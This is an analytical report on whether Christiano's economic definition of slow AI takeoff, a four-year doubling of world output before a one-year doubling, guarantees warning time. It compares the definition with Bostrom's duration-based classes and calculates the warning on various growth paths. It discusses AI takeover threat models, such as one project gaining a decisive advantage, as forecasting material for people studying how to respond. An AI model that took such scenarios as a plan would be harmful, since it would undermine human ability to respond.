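# How Much Warning Do Economic Definitions of Slow AI Takeoff Guarantee?

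## Where the four-year doubling criterion comes from and what it was meant to show

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how fast it will be, mainly because its speed affects how much people could do about a dangerous system once trouble appeared. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test under which a takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. His argument concerned how far AI will already have changed the world by the time the most powerful systems arrive. The test caught on, and many readers now take it to mean that people will have several years to see what is happening and respond. However, the test doesn't directly give a number of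 years, so that has to be worked out separately.

### Growth rates and doubling times

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. If output grows at a steady yearly rate g, after n years it is (1 + g)^n times its starting level. Setting that multiple equal to 2 gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after four years (start = 1) |
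|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.13 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.22 |
| 9% | 8 years | 1.41 |
| 19% | 4 years | 2.0 |
| 41% | 2 years | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.1 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* puts the world economy's historical average growth at 3.5% a year, which doubles output in about 20 years. It takes 30% a year as the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, a rate it calls unprecedented even for poor countries catching up with rich ones. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, which is below that threshold but more than five times the historical average. One of the two debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* says that ten years of 20% growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at 2%, the annual rate at which output per person grew in the twentieth century.

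The 19% annual growth rate is an average. Output that grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years also doubles in four years, and growth during a takeoff would presumably be closer to this accelerating pattern than to a constant rate.

### Bostrom's classes

Before Christiano's essay, most writers measured takeoff in calendar time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* how long it would take to get from a machine of human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. The starting point is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the cognitive work people do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's categories as slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries, moderate takeoff, which takes months or years, and fast takeoff, which takes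 minutes to days.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration because duration determines which responses are feasible. If a takeoff lasts decades, people can adapt as it happens, but if it lasts hours, they can rely only on preparations they have already made. One reader's 2020 notes on *Superintelligence* quote Bostrom on the second case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

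Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. In his model, a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort people or machines put into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. Effort should rise once AI reaches human level, because that will attract money and talent, and again when the AI begins to do most of the work. If improvement does not get much harder at the same time, progress speeds up sharply.

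Other writers gave the same reason for caring about duration. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, a 2016 risk analysis, defines a hard takeoff as one that leaves no opportunity for human intervention and a soft takeoff as one that leaves a good deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord wrote that safety researchers, who today work without knowing what form advanced AI will take, would have time in a slow takeoff to see the threat and fit their work to it. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow several hundredfold.

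In this literature, "slow" roughly means "with time to respond", and it describes the AI systems, not the economy. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) explicitly defines takeoff speed as the rate of change in the AI systems' level of intelligence, as distinct from the changes people perceive in the world around them. Christiano's test instead measures the changes in the world.

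### What Christiano argued

Christiano published his essay on 24 February 2018 on his blog, The Sideways View. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year stretch before it doubled over any one-year stretch, and that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Exactly how the stretches in each pair must be ordered is open to interpretation. In growth rates, he expected the world to average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%, and about 9% for eight years before it averaged 41% for two. He chose output because he thought it a good barometer for the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages.

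He described the view he opposed as one in which weaker AI systems may matter somewhat but are insignificant compared with the real AGI, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

Christiano argued against the leap by saying that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. AI that is "merely very powerful" will not produce growth of 100% a year, but it might produce 50%, and Christiano thought the two would probably be years apart, rather than months or decades.

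The four-year doubling follows from this almost by arithmetic. Two years of 50% annual growth multiply output by 2.25. So if the world economy grows at that rate for two years, and output did not shrink over the two years before, a four-year doubling will have happened by the time growth reaches 100%.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come first and matter a great deal, partly because building it would be profitable. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world, since its developer would earn enormous profits for those six months. He also pointed to other technologies, where a cruder version usually does much of what the finished one does, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

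Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are fairly similar, yet humans run the planet and chimpanzees do not. If AI development resembles that history, the last system before AGI will be about as useful as a chimpanzee and will have little effect on the economy. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers, he argued, will be optimising for usefulness all along, so they will make such improvements as soon as they can.

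He replied similarly to the argument from self-improvement, saying that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it.

That reply establishes that a mediocre stage exists but not how long it lasts, which could be five years or five days. The claim that a slightly worse system comes first is close to a truism, but the argument also depends on that system coming early enough, and on firms and governments adopting it widely enough, to double the world economy. This is an empirical forecast, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, rejects it in the exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano was not certain of it either. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

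### Slow takeoff means larger effects, sooner

Christiano said that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after. In the fast view, AGI arrives in a world that looks much like 2018, except that one project is about to gain a decisive advantage. He expected AGI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people have probably noticed. He thought the question worth settling because a strategy that suits one of these worlds may be useless in the other.

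"Slow" is therefore a confusing word for his view, because on that view AI affects the world more, and sooner, than in a fast takeoff. Suppose that in two worlds the first one-year doubling of output begins twelve years from now. In the fast world, output grows at 3% a year until then and reaches 1.4 times today's level. In the slow world, output doubles over eight years and again over the next four, reaching four times today's level. Just before the one-year doubling, the slow world is nearly three times as rich as the fast one, and its growth has been visibly abnormal for years.

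The claim depends on the example's assumption that the date of the one-year doubling is fixed. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they often expect the big effects to be further from today too. He is right about the dates. Christiano's statement is safest when read as saying that the slower the takeoff, the more has already happened by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

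### How the criterion became a promise of warning

Bostrom calls a takeoff "slow" based on how long it lasts, while Christiano's criterion for "slow" specifies only the order of two events. It requires world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period, but doesn't set how much time must pass between the two. The four years are the time output takes to double, not the time left after it has doubled.

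The two definitions still soon appeared side by side. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, lists Bostrom's three classes, notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and then gives Christiano's test as a way to make "slow takeoff" precise. Christiano expected a gap of years between 50% growth and 100% growth, which would put his slow takeoff in Bostrom's moderate class, if the two scales can be compared at all. A reader who sees the definitions together could easily mistake Christiano's test for a more precise version of Bostrom's slow class, which covers takeoffs that last at least decades.

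The definition spread anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who opposes it, acknowledged in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that it had received a lot of uptake. The older idea that a slow takeoff leaves time to respond spread with it. The Astral Codex Ten account argues that if output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, it will become obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns apocalyptic, leaving time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. A fast takeoff, by contrast, comes without much warning. The post advises that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you need to get every technical detail right in advance and the more you should invest in the capacity to steer governments and companies.

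People who don't use Christiano's test also reason this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of inference, records the inference that if there is no fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs of AGI. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the converse point that a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the problem of controlling AI if people had not already solved it.

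The inference has some support, since Christiano did expect people to notice. But people may notice only partly, and may make limited use of what they notice. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* sets out the case for slow takeoff and accepts that people could experiment with precursor systems before any of them became catastrophic. But it questions how much this would help if the dangers of a vastly superhuman AI do not resemble those of an AI with twice human abilities. It also suggests that when capabilities grow gradually, researchers may take each small step without weighing the risk carefully.

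*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines a discontinuous takeoff as one much faster than past trends would have predicted, and points out that a takeoff can be fast and still continuous. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is too steep to ski down safely. Christiano is essentially arguing against jumps. His estimate that the gap would last years is a separate judgement, which his criterion does not include.

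Economic growth may also lag behind AI capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that AI could go from human level to well beyond it too quickly for governments to keep up, even while it spreads slowly through the wider economy.

### What a planner would need to know

A government can't tell from the four-year doubling criterion alone whether it would have time to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or build an inspection regime between the first clear economic sign of a takeoff and runaway growth. It must decide when the warning period starts, which could be the first year of unusual growth, the end of the four-year doubling, or the day statisticians publish the figures that reveal it. It must also decide whether the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, and it needs some idea of the path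 growth will take, because many different paths put the doublings in the same order. Finally, it has to ask whether the warning period should end when the one-year doubling starts, since Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both think people may lose the ability to change the outcome before growth has accelerated at all.

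## Stating the criterion exactly and finding the least warning it guarantees

Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of world output to come "before" the first one-year doubling. Each doubling has a beginning and an end, so the amount of warning depends on which of these moments "before" refers to. On one reading, the test excludes almost nothing; on the other, it excludes more but still guarantees far less than four years of warning. The calculations below are original and use only the definitions, so anyone can check them with a calculator.

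### Two readings of "before"

Let Y(t) be world output at time t, expressed as an annual rate. A four-year doubling ends at time t if Y(t) is at least twice Y(t − 4), and a one-year doubling ends at t if Y(t) is at least twice Y(t − 1). Let D4 be the earliest time at which a four-year doubling ends, and D1 the earliest time at which a one-year doubling ends. The first four-year doubling begins at D4 − 4 and the first one-year doubling at D1 − 1. Either can begin on any date, not just 1 January.

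On the loose reading, a takeoff is slow if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling ends (D4 < D1). On the strict reading, it is slow if the four-year doubling ends no later than the one-year doubling begins (D4 ≤ D1 − 1).

Christiano wrote of a "complete" four-year interval, which suggests that he meant the strict reading. Kokotajlo takes him that way in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where the four-year doubling comes before "the start" of the one-year doubling. The historical survey in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) also uses the strict reading.

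The loose reading is still an easy mistake to make. Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events, has a question about Christiano's companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. That question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), compares the dates on which the two doublings are completed.

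### Why the loose reading excludes almost nothing

Suppose an economy ends a one-year doubling at D1, so that Y(D1) is at least twice Y(D1 − 1). Suppose also that output was higher at D1 − 1 than at D1 − 4, as it will be in any steadily growing economy. Then Y(D1) is more than twice Y(D1 − 4), so a four-year doubling has also ended by D1. If output rises without instantaneous jumps, it passed twice Y(D1 − 4) before D1, so the four-year doubling ended earlier. Under these assumptions, D4 comes before D1 however fast the takeoff is.

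For example, suppose output has grown at 3% a year for decades and then rises tenfold in a six-hour afternoon, by the same amount each minute. Four years earlier, output was 1/1.126 of its morning level, so the four-year doubling is complete once output reaches 1.78 times the morning level. One year earlier, output was 1/1.03 of the morning level, so the one-year doubling is complete at 1.94 times. The four-year doubling therefore finishes about seven minutes before the one-year doubling, which makes this a slow takeoff on the loose reading.

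The only exceptions follow a slump. If output falls from 100 to 70 over three years and then doubles to 140 in the fourth, it has doubled in one year but is only 1.4 times its level four years before. So the loose reading separates takeoffs that follow a severe depression from those that do not, which is not the distinction the criterion was meant to draw.

The same proof works for eight-year and two-year doublings. In a growing economy, any two-year doubling also completes an eight-year doubling. Taken literally, the Metaculus question is therefore about whether an eight-year doubling will happen by the end of 2049, when the question is due to settle. The 45 forecasters who had answered by September 2025 put the chance at 61%. That may be a sensible estimate of the chance that growth will reach about 9% a year for eight years, but it contains very little information about how abruptly growth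 will rise.

### What the strict reading guarantees

Under the strict reading, D4 is no later than D1 − 1. The four-year doubling begins at D4 − 4, so it begins at least four years before the one-year doubling begins and at least five years before that doubling ends. The belief that a slow takeoff gives four years' warning is therefore true if warning is counted from the start of the four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling.

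Nobody can recognise the beginning of the four-year doubling when it happens, because growth may be normal then and for years afterwards. People can date the beginning only once output has doubled. They can, however, notice the first abnormal growth, which must come at or before D4, since four years of growth at 5% or less multiply output by at most 1.22. The strict reading sets no minimum time between that first abnormal growth and D4. It also requires no gap between D4 and the start of the one-year doubling, since D4 may equal D1 − 1.

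| Counting from | Least time to the start of the first one-year doubling | Least time to its end |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the four-year doubling | 4 years | 5 years |
| First abnormal growth | 0 | 1 year |
| End of the four-year doubling | 0 | 1 year |

Growth that accelerates without a sudden jump in output can reach the zeros in the last row exactly. The warning counted from the first abnormal growth falls to zero only on an odder path, where output jumps and then stalls. Without a jump, the least warning by that count is about a year.

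### One abnormal year is enough

Suppose output starts at 100 after a long period of 3% growth and grows by 3%, 3%, 3%, 83% and 100% in the next five years, at a steady pace within each year. The 83% is rounded from 83.03%, the growth needed for output to double by the end of the fourth year. At exactly 83%, output would reach only 199.97.

| Year | Growth | Output at year's end | Multiple of output four years earlier |
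|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103.0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 3% | 106.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3% | 109.3 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 83.03% | 200.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 400.0 | 3.88 |

The first four-year doubling ends with year 4. No one-year doubling has happened by then, because growth was below 100% even in the fastest year. Any twelve months that straddle years 4 and 5 also fall short of a doubling, because they include some growth at the slower rate. The first one-year doubling is therefore year 5, which begins just as the four-year doubling ends. This is a slow takeoff under the strict reading.

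A person living through it would see three ordinary years, then one in which the world economy nearly doubled, then one in which it did double. The warning is one year from onset (the start of the first year with growth above 5%) and zero from completion. Statisticians would also need time to publish the figures for year 4, and by then year 5 would already be under way.

For the warning to be longer, abnormal growth must start earlier and be milder. If growth is 3% beforehand, output can double over four years with two abnormal years at 37%, three at 25%, or four at 19%. Only the last gives the four years of warning that readers usually expect, because growth is abnormal throughout the interval. Christiano thought 50% growth would probably come years before 100%. At a steady 50%, the four-year doubling ends about a year and a half after growth leaves 3%. People would have much more warning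 if growth stayed at 50% for several years, but the criterion does not require that.

### How close to zero the warning can get

The abnormal year can shrink further if output moves in jumps. Suppose output has grown at 3% a year up to a level of 100 and then jumps to 178 overnight. The four-year doubling is complete, since output is just over twice its level of four years earlier (88.8), but no one-year doubling has occurred, since output is only 1.83 times its level of one year earlier (97.1). Output then stays at 178 for exactly a year before jumping to 356.

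The first one-year doubling runs from just after the first leap to the second leap. The four-year doubling ends as the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow under the strict reading. The first sign of anything unusual appears just as the one-year doubling begins, exactly one year before it ends.

This path is contrived, because the world economy would have to grow by more than three quarters all at once, stall for a year, and then do it again. The stall is necessary. If output rose by more than about 12% within a year of the first jump, it would reach 200, twice its level just before that jump. A one-year doubling would then have begun before the four-year doubling ended, and the takeoff would be fast.

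A more reasonable assumption is that growth never slows once it starts to rise. Growth then cannot exceed 100% a year at any moment before the first one-year doubling begins, because output would more than double over the following twelve months. This limits how quickly the four-year doubling can finish. Starting from 3% growth, the quickest route is about 3.13 years at 3%, which multiplies output by 1.097, followed by 0.87 years at just under 100%, which multiplies it by 1.823, for a total factor of 2. The least warning from first abnormal growth to the start of the one-year doubling is therefore about ten and a half months.

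The same calculation shows how small a difference in growth can separate a slow takeoff from a fast one. If growth leaps overnight from 3% a year to 99%, stays there for ten and a half months, and then reaches 100%, the four-year doubling is over by the time the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead leaps overnight from 3% to 100%, the one-year doubling begins that day and the four-year doubling ends ten and a half months later, so the takeoff is fast. The leap would be just as abrupt in both cases, and output would be almost exactly the same at every date in the first year, so people would have practically the same experience.

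Under the strict reading, a takeoff can count as slow even if growth changes regime almost instantly, provided that the new growth rate is at first slightly below 100%. The test excludes the leap from 3% to 3,000% that Christiano was arguing against, but it allows a sudden leap to 99%, which is nearly as alarming.

### Ten years of warning that count as fast

The test also errs in the opposite direction. Suppose growth rises from 3% to 18% a year, stays there for ten years, and then output doubles in the eleventh. By the end of the tenth year, output is 5.2 times what it was at the start of the decade. Everyone would know that something extraordinary was happening, and governments would have had ten years of warning, which is several electoral cycles in most democracies.

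At 18% a year, however, output grows by a factor of only 1.94 in four years, so no four-year doubling ends during the decade. When growth rises to 100% at the start of year 11, the first four-year doubling ends about three weeks later, after the one-year doubling has begun. Under the strict reading, this is a fast takeoff. At 19% a year, output would have doubled in just under four years and the takeoff would have been slow.

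Both of these paths get the opposite verdict under Christiano's eight-before-two prediction, although he introduced it with "similarly" and readers tend to treat it as a restatement of the headline version. Every row of the table assumes earlier growth of 3%, and all verdicts use the strict reading.

| Path | Warning from onset | Four years before one | Eight years before two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 83%, then 100% | 1 year | Slow | Fast |
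| Ten years at 18%, then 100% | 10 years | Fast | Slow |

On the 18% path, the first eight-year doubling ends about 3.4 years into the decade. The first two-year doubling begins more than five years later, at about 8.7 years, because it must include part of the 100% year. On the path with one abnormal year, the first two-year doubling begins about eleven months before that year starts, and the eight-year doubling ends only towards the end of that year, so the doublings do not happen in the required order.

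The eight-before-two rule classifies both of these examples the way most people would want, for a general reason. In a growing economy, the first two-year doubling ends no later than the first one-year doubling, by the same argument that showed the loose reading to be empty. The two-year doubling therefore begins at least one year before the one-year doubling does. The strict eight-before-two rule requires the eight-year doubling to end before the two-year doubling begins, so it guarantees at least one year between the end of the eight-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling. The four-before-one rule guarantees no gap, and a twelve-before-three rule would guarantee two years.

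The gain is larger when one counts from the first abnormal growth. If growth never slows, eight-before-two guarantees about 2.4 years from that moment to the start of the one-year doubling, compared with ten and a half months for four-before-one. Even 2.4 years is much less than eight years, or four.

The part of Christiano's prediction in brackets does more to guarantee warning than the part that people quote. Kokotajlo's paraphrase and the better-known Metaculus question both omit the bracketed part. To guarantee warning time, the criterion should include both conditions, stated strictly.

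### When output never doubles in a year

All of this assumes that a one-year doubling eventually happens, which some economists doubt. Growth could rise to 25% and level off because factories, mines and power plants take time to build. Governments could restrain it. A catastrophe could end ordinary economic life before growth got anywhere near 100%.

In all these cases D1 does not exist, so "before the first one-year doubling" is undefined. The obvious fix is to treat D1 as infinitely late. Any four-year doubling would then come before it, and a world that reached 25% growth and stayed there would count as a slow takeoff. That seems acceptable if the world stays prosperous, but much less so if output doubles in four years and a catastrophe follows, because the takeoff with the worst outcome would then be classified as slow.

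Defining fast takeoff doesn't solve the problem either. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing definitions, treats Christiano's fast takeoff as the negation of his slow one. Read literally, this makes a world that grows at 3% forever a fast takeoff, because its output never doubles within four years. The catalogue avoids this result by adding a third category, "no takeoff", for worlds in which output never doubles within a year.

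But it then also describes "no takeoff" as the belief that growth will not rise to a very high level, perhaps above 30% in a year. The two descriptions differ when growth peaks between 30% and 100%. If growth settled at 60% a year, that would count as a takeoff only under the second description. The economy would double about every year and a half, which most people would consider a real change.

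Forecasters seem to have handled the missing case in different ways. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turns Christiano's prediction into a yes-or-no question due to resolve at the start of 2050. In October 2025 its forecasters gave "yes" a probability of 57%, while 92 forecasters gave 43% to a simpler question, Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), which asks whether any such interval will occur before 2050.

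If "yes" on Christiano's question requires a four-year doubling by 2050, it can't be more probable than such a doubling, yet its forecast was 14 points higher. Part of the difference may come from the different groups who answered, since Christiano's question had more than twice as many respondents. More likely, many of them assumed a one-year doubling would happen eventually and estimated the chance that a four-year doubling would come first. In that case, the 57% applies only if output does at some point double within a year, and it doesn't account for how likely that is.

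## Working out the warning on smooth growth paths and on AI-driven ones

Nobody forecasts the odd growth paths that cut a slow takeoff's warning to a year. Some people expect world output to accelerate smoothly, continuing what they see as a trend of the past few thousand years. Others expect AI to grow much faster than the rest of the economy, with overall growth looking ordinary until AI is a large share of output. A smooth path at the pace Christiano expected gives 18 years of abnormal growth before the first one-year doubling begins, and a typical AI-driven path gives about four years. Unattributed calculations are original to this report.

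### Smooth acceleration

The doubling-time ratio, q, is the time output takes to double divided by the time its next doubling takes. If q is 2, a 16-year doubling is followed by doublings of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Tom Davidson, who wrote the *Takeoff speeds report* for the funder Open Philanthropy, regards this ratio as the key quantity behind Christiano's test.

Suppose q stays constant, whichever date one starts measuring from. After a doubling that lasted T years, the next ones last T/q, T/q², T/q³ and so on. These add up to T/(q − 1) years, so output would become infinite that long after the first doubling ended. Real output can't do that, but the imaginary date is a convenient point to count back from. The four-year doubling ends 4/(q − 1) years before it. The one-year doubling ends 1/(q − 1) years before it and begins a year earlier still. The warning from completion is the gap between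 the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling:

4/(q − 1) − 1/(q − 1) − 1 = (4 − q)/(q − 1) years

This is 5 years when q is 1.5, 2 years when q is 2, half a year when q is 3, and zero when q is 4. If q is above 4, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends, and the takeoff is fast. So on a smooth path, the strict reading of the criterion only requires that q be no more than 4.

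The warning from onset is much longer. When q is 2, output is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the imaginary date. Counting back from the one-year doubling, annual growth is 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on, which is 100% divided by successive whole numbers. Growth first exceeds 5% in the year that begins 18 years before the one-year doubling. For other values of q, output is proportional to the years left raised to the power −ln 2/ln q. Counting back in whole years gives a warning from onset of 32 years when q is 1.5, 11 years when q is 3, and 9 years when q is 4.

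A fast takeoff can still give warning. If q is 8, the first four-year doubling ends about seven months after the one-year doubling has begun, so the criterion is not met, but growth has been above 5% for six years by then. By contrast, the takeoff with a single 83% year before its one-year doubling meets the criterion and gives one year of warning from onset. Most of the long warning that people associate with a slow takeoff comes from assuming that growth is smooth, and the criterion adds little.

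Even on a smooth path, people might not recognise the early years as a warning. When q is 2, growth reaches 10% nine years before the one-year doubling. By Davidson's account, the world economy last grew by more than 5% in 2006, so one year of growth above 5% would hardly prove that a takeoff had begun. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo discussed a path on which US output doubles in 15 years and then in seven. He suggested that economists could respectably attribute the faster growth to recovery and noise until about the fifth year of the seven-year doubling. If world output followed the q = 2 path, that fifth year would end seven years before the one-year doubling began, so most people would accept only seven of the 18 years as warning.

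A smooth path also takes a long time to reach a one-year doubling. Starting from 3% growth, that doubling begins after about 32 years if q is 2 and about 16 years if q is 4. So anyone who expects it to begin before the early 2040s must expect either a q above 4, which is too high for a smooth path to count as slow, or a path that isn't smooth.

### Has growth accelerated smoothly in the past?

Christiano based his expectation of smooth acceleration on history. In *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), he listed successive doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. These took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. He thought acceleration would eventually resume and sketched future doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. If growth is steady within each of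 those doublings, the warning is 17 years from onset and about 16 months from completion.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculated the ratios from a different series, which David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, had assembled back to 10,000 BCE. These are the most recent nine, with the average yearly growth that each doubling implies:

| Doubling ending in | Years it took | Average growth per year | Ratio to the one before |
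|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

The ratios are approximate because estimates exist only for scattered years, so the doublings don't fit neatly end to end. During the long acceleration up to 1913, the ratios stayed between 2 and 3. If a future acceleration had the same ratios, the warning from completion would be between nine months and two years. All five ratios since 1913 are below 2, and one is below 1, which means growth slowed.

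Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano had guessed that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson guessed that a couple of them would be 3 or 4 during the transition and that they would then settle slightly below 2. He also put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, though nothing in the table comes close to that.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the whole series with a single curve on which growth speeds up as output rises. In a comment on another historical study, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gave the equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, which he estimated at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so q is about 1.46, and the warning is five and a half years from completion and 34 from onset. AI Impacts' *Historical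 economic growth trends* found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with the size of the economy, which makes B about 1 and q about 2.

However, the economy is already growing more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. His median date for infinite output was 2047, and a smooth curve reaching that point with his value of B would have had output growing by more than 6% a year in 2019. The latest doubling in Davidson's table took 19 years, which implies growth of less than 4% a year. Roodman reported the misfit himself, after fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and the figures since 1990 were all low. Growth therefore rose more abruptly in the nineteenth century than a smooth trend would suggest, and recent growth has been slower than such a trend.

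A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* drew a stronger conclusion from the recent slowdown and suggested that the highest growth rates might already be in the past. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3.5% a year after its size had doubled three more times. Before then, growth had almost always been faster after three doublings. AI could still drive a new acceleration, but that would be a break with the past sixty years, and it need not be smooth.

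### Two ancient cases that broke the criterion

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which coincides with the beginning of agriculture, with no sign that it had earlier doubled in 24,000 years or less. The period after 1300 came close, since output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200, but it doesn't count because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period.

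Taken at face value, these cases are precedents for a fast takeoff, but they rest on very little evidence. In the older case, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a few data points. Output had risen by $0.6 billion over the last 15,000 years before 10,000 BC and needed to rise by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace. The figures behind both cases come mostly from DeLong, who multiplied estimates of ancient population by estimates of income. Much of this literature uses population figures from the demographers McEvedy and Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

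Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines several such datasets and calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. It traces one economist's widely used estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Both of AI Impacts' cases fall within that period. Garfinkel concludes that the Industrial Revolution might have been a one-off change rather than the continuation of a very long acceleration.

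Christiano, replying to him, provisionally accepted that estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show whether growth was accelerating. But he argued that the more reliable data since 1500 fit continuous acceleration much better than a few sudden jumps between constant growth rates. The doubt about ancient data weakens both sides, because it undermines the long smooth trend before 1500 and, equally, the two cases in which output broke that trend. That leaves a few centuries of fairly good evidence containing one large acceleration, with ratios between 2 and 3.

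Roodman found it plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. He also pointed out that a history of episodes doesn't make an explosion less likely. The economist Robin Hanson had already shown why. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world history as a succession of growth modes called hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew at its own constant rate, more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a new mode sped growth up by a similar factor, output would double every one to three weeks.

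### Adding AI output to human output

In Hanson's simplest version, a new growth mode grows alongside the old one until it is large enough to dominate total output. Total growth stays low for most of this time because the fast-growing part of the economy is still tiny. The additive model of an AI takeoff uses the same idea. In that model, world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output multiplies by a fixed factor each year.

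The model comes from a reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which argued that AI might develop gradually and still have no major effect on GDP until it was close to transforming the economy. Christiano almost certainly wrote the reply, because the writer refers to the original forecast as his own. He guessed that AI revenue was then in the billions of dollars, which suggests a date around 2023.

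Christiano's reply assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of AI and human output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output rises from about 100% to about 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Human output also grows during those years, so the total more than doubles and the takeoff counts as slow.

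The exact figures depend on how fast human output grows. The table below assumes 3% a year and gives AI output as a share of human output at the start of each year.

| Year begins | AI share, if AI triples | Growth | AI share, if AI quadruples | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 1.3% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 3 years before | 3.9% | 10% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 2 years before | 11% | 23% | 3.2% | 12% |
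| 1 year before | 33% | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| One-year doubling | 97% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, total output grows by a factor of 2.19 in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples each year, total output grows by a factor of only 1.67 in those four years, so the takeoff is fast. The switch from slow to fast happens at a yearly factor of about 3.2, close to Christiano's estimate of roughly three.

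But the warning hardly changes at that point. Tripling gives four years of warning from onset, and quadrupling gives three. The first four-year doubling ends only about two months before the one-year doubling begins in the slow case, and about four months after it begins in the fast case. A government would have roughly the same chance to respond in either takeoff, although one counts as slow and the other as fast.

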